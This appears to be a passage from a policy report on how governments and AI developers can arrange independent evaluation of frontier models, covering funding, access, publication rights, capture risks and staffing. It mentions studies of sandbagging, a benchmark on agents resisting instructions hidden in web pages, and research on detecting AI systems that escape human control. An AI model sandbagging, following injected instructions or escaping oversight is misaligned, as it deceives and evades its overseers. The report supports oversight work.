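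The developer would test the model anyway, so an outsider adds independence. The first choice is therefore a memorandum with a government institute, under which public money pays everyone who judges the model. The institute should own its findings and publish a summary within a fixed time. The main weakness is that the developer can withdraw the model from testing whenever it likes.

The second-best arrangement is a private evaluator working inside the company. The evaluator can see internal documents and talk to engineers every day, unlike a government team with a few weeks of remote access, but the developer still sets the terms. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that they got less than the employee-level access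 Sam Altman had promised in September.

An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator could also shop around for a favourable result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the private market for AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities full of risky mortgages.

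Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring companies to pay into a fund. Its administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. Some members of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would presumably get more work from such a fund. The fund would still remove the evaluator's incentive to please the company it evaluates, which the voluntary arrangements of 2026 leave in place.

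A developer should choose a private evaluator over a government laboratory if the government's testers cannot publish their findings. An American developer that wants a public verdict should therefore currently choose a private evaluator, and also give CAISI the same model for tests that need secret knowledge. A developer in Britain should still choose UK AISI.

Testers should write down beforehand which results would count as a failure. Otherwise, a team can spend a month inside a company, read everything it asks for and still have no clear answer, a danger summed up by the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The science is also unsettled. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) described doubts about both the evaluators' methods and their independence.

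### A public benchmark

Suppose a government wants a set of 1,000 tasks that anyone can use to compare how well AI agents resist instructions hidden in web pages. Researchers can build and test it with products already on sale, so they don't need a developer's permission. The hard parts are writing good tasks and finding an owner that competing companies all trust.

A government should buy this benchmark through a procurement contract with a university or non-profit organisation. The contract can specify the number and format of the tasks, and should include the right to publish them. The government might publish 800 tasks and keep 200 hidden, because a model that scored 90 per cent on the published tasks but only 70 per cent on similar hidden ones would probably have trained on the answers. If the supplier gives up, the contract should let the government take the work done so far and hire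 somebody else.

Developers can contribute by giving the supplier free use of their models, on the same terms for all. Developers already publish many benchmarks, so a government should pay only for one that they have neglected or would not trust if a rival wrote it. A cooperative agreement is the second choice, but it would be better if nobody yet knew how to measure the ability in question.

### The arrangements compared

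A large developer receives no public cash in any of these four projects. The table covers the full range of arrangements, and its last column gives the likely effect on research if a large developer is involved.

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who supplies the scarce input? | Who owns and publishes? | Who can leave? | What does it add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Government | The recipient's researchers | Recipient, usually freely | Recipient can stop; agency can end it under its terms | Almost nothing if paid to the developer; much more at a university |
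| Cooperative agreement | Government | Recipient and agency staff | Mostly the recipient | As for a grant | Little for the developer; useful where officials have rare expertise |
| Pooled fund | Companies, governments and charities | Donors' money and computing time | Researchers; terms vary | Donors can refuse to renew | Independent work that the developer would not do itself |
| CRADA | Each side; the company may also pay the laboratory | Both sides | Usually the inventor, with a licence for the other side | Either, usually after 30 days | A lot if the laboratory has rare knowledge |
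| NIST's consortium | Members, $1,000 a year each | Members | Joint inventions are free to all | Members, after 30 days | Shared standards; little evidence so far |
| Memorandum | Each side pays its own costs | The developer's models | Often unclear | Either, at any time | An independent check |
| Classified laboratory work | Depends on the agreement | Government knowledge | Government keeps the secrets | Depends on the agreement | Work that is impossible without the government |
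| Procurement contract | Government | Supplier | The contract decides | Government can usually cancel; supplier may owe damages | Little from the developer; more from specialists |
| Other transaction | Government, sometimes with the company | The developer's prototype | Negotiable | Negotiable | Depends on the conditions |
| Prize | Government and sponsors | Competitors | The rules decide | Competitors, at any time | New methods where success is easy to measure |
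| Sharing between developers | Each developer | Developers' models and warnings | Usually private | Any of them | Less duplication and faster warnings |

### Combining arrangements

Many projects need arrangements from more than one row of the table. Suppose a developer gives £5 million to a fund that UK AISI runs, and the fund pays 11 university teams to study sandbagging. Three of the teams need to see a closed model's internal activity. The fund cannot provide that access, so the developer also signs a memorandum on it with UK AISI.

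If the developer waits until after the awards to decide who gets access, it can favour friendly teams and refuse the others, even though it had no vote on the funding. It should therefore promise, before the competition opens, to give access to any winning team that meets published security rules.

The grant and the access agreement can also contradict each other. The grant may let a university publish freely while the agreement lets the developer delay a paper for a year. UK AISI could prevent this by withholding the money until it has seen an access agreement whose publication terms match the grant's.

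The researchers also need something to study if the developer withdraws access to its model. Their proposals could name a fallback model with freely downloadable weights, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The results might apply less to the developer's own model, but the team would not have to dismiss anyone.

A developer can also sign a CRADA for building tests and a separate memorandum for judging models, so that its money doesn't go to the people doing the judging. Preparing two agreements takes lawyers' time, which a small office has little of, so it would be worth writing a standard pair that can be reused.

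### Dependence on the richer partner

A public laboratory that works with a frontier developer usually needs the developer more than the developer needs it. If CAISI annoys a company, it may lose access to the model, the borrowed engineers and the data for its next study, while the company loses a reviewer it can partly replace. The laboratory may therefore stop asking for things it expects the company to refuse, even if the company never makes a threat.

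Economists call it regulatory capture when special interests bend the state's actions to suit themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI makes capture more likely because the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who realise how little they know ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.

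Public researchers have faced this problem before. In 1998 the plant biology department at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted $25 million over five years from the Swiss company Novartis. Novartis got two of the five seats on the committee that distributed the money, and the first chance to negotiate licences for about a third of the department's discoveries. The scientists got access to the company's private genetic data, which they wanted for much the same reason that safety researchers want access to closed models.

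In 2004, a team led by Lawrence Busch of Michigan State University reviewed the deal and found that neither the critics' worst fears nor the supporters' greatest hopes had come true. But it advised universities against agreements that tie a whole department to one company. By then Syngenta, the company's successor, had let the deal lapse. CAISI is in a better position than Berkeley was, because it has agreements with five developers and can carry on if one leaves.

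Borrowed staff can cause more serious trouble. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its aircraft certification work. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had recently crashed, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of safety concerns and had not told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents had reported undue pressure.

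An engineer on loan from a developer to CAISI would face a similar conflict. The comparison is not exact, because CAISI does not certify models and its own staff would lead the tests. But the FAA had far more money and legal power than CAISI, and still came to rely on the company it was checking.

### Public computing power

A laboratory with its own computers can continue some of its research when a developer withdraws, but it will not match the developer's computing power. OpenAI's data centres had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs dont use most AI compute*. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100, which gives it about 1/310 of OpenAI's computing power.

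But studying a model takes much less computing power than training one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra. If each takes up one byte, 35 H100s could hold the model in memory, and a few hundred could support serious experiments on it. Renting 1,000 for a year at an assumed price of $2 an hour each would cost $17.5 million. Most rich governments could easily afford that, though it is more than CAISI's working budget.

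Public computers would therefore help interpretability research and university teams a lot, but they would not provide access to a closed model before its release, which is where dependence on the developer is greatest.

### Publication rights

A publication clause like the consortium's 30-day review imposes almost no burden and protects the laboratory against the most common kind of pressure. The two sides should also name a neutral person in advance to settle disputes about what the developer can remove.

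Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and a supervising body, and giving the public a short statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. They would also let evaluators conclude that they had too little evidence to judge, which is useful because a developer could not then pass by withholding information.

Testers should also disclose when developers refuse them access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to give UK AISI a model before its release. Publishing a yearly list of the models the institute requested but did not get would require ministers' consent but no new law.

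Only a statute could protect the right to publish from the laboratory's own government.

### Rules for borrowed staff

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control, says that a monitoring body will in practice need computing time, model access and seconded staff from developers. It adds that explicit agreements must stop this help from influencing what the body studies or publishes.

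Such an agreement could let seconded engineers build tests but bar them from judging any model from their employer or one of its competitors. It could also require them to wait a year before returning to work on anything they had tested. Limiting them to perhaps one in five of the technical staff would let the laboratory keep working if a company recalled them all at once.

Financial conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because many employees of AI developers own shares in their company. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or a close relative hold shares. A strict version of this rule would exclude many of the best-qualified people, so the laboratory could let shareholders build tests but not judge models.

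No such rule can remove shared assumptions. Evaluators and developers' employees often know each other socially and think about AI risk in similar ways, so they may overlook the same things without any improper motive. Hiring people from aviation safety or public health would help. An idea that Kalkar and colleagues take from forensic science would also help. Some forensic laboratories hide test cases among their staff's ordinary work, and an outside body could similarly give CAISI a model with a known flaw and check whether CAISI's report mentioned the flaw.

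Links to a developer can also damage a laboratory politically. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days, and Transformer reported that observers attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of his former employer, Anthropic. A wider mix of recruits would make it harder to dismiss CAISI as favouring any one company.

### A legal right of access

A statutory right of access would do most to strengthen the government laboratory's position, because a developer could no longer end a test by withdrawing its model. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives such a right to researchers studying large online platforms. They must show that the data they want are necessary and proportionate, and the platform can propose another way of answering the question. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar procedure for AI, with an arbitrator to settle disputes.

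A right to request information from one organisation is of little use if another organisation holds it. Michigan's auditors asked the state's unemployment agency for data about its automated system, but the agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, and could not supply credible, complete data in time. A law on AI testing would have to apply directly to the developer and set deadlines.

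American states have started with private evaluators instead of public laboratories. A July 2026 Illinois law requires large frontier developers to have independent audits of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. A California law passed in September creates a system for approving evaluators but does not require any developer to use one. Neither law gives CAISI a right to examine anything.

A narrow right of access would give developers less reason to stop volunteering more than the law requires. Congress could guarantee CAISI a few weeks with each of the most capable models before the developer releases it or starts using it widely internally, and leave joint research, internal documents and engineers' time to voluntary agreements. CAISI could then negotiate for those extras without risking its access to the models.

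The government laboratory would still need its own money to choose its own research questions. If CAISI reserved a fifth of its budget for questions no developer had suggested or agreed to support, that would provide about $3 million a year, enough for a ten-person team and some computing.
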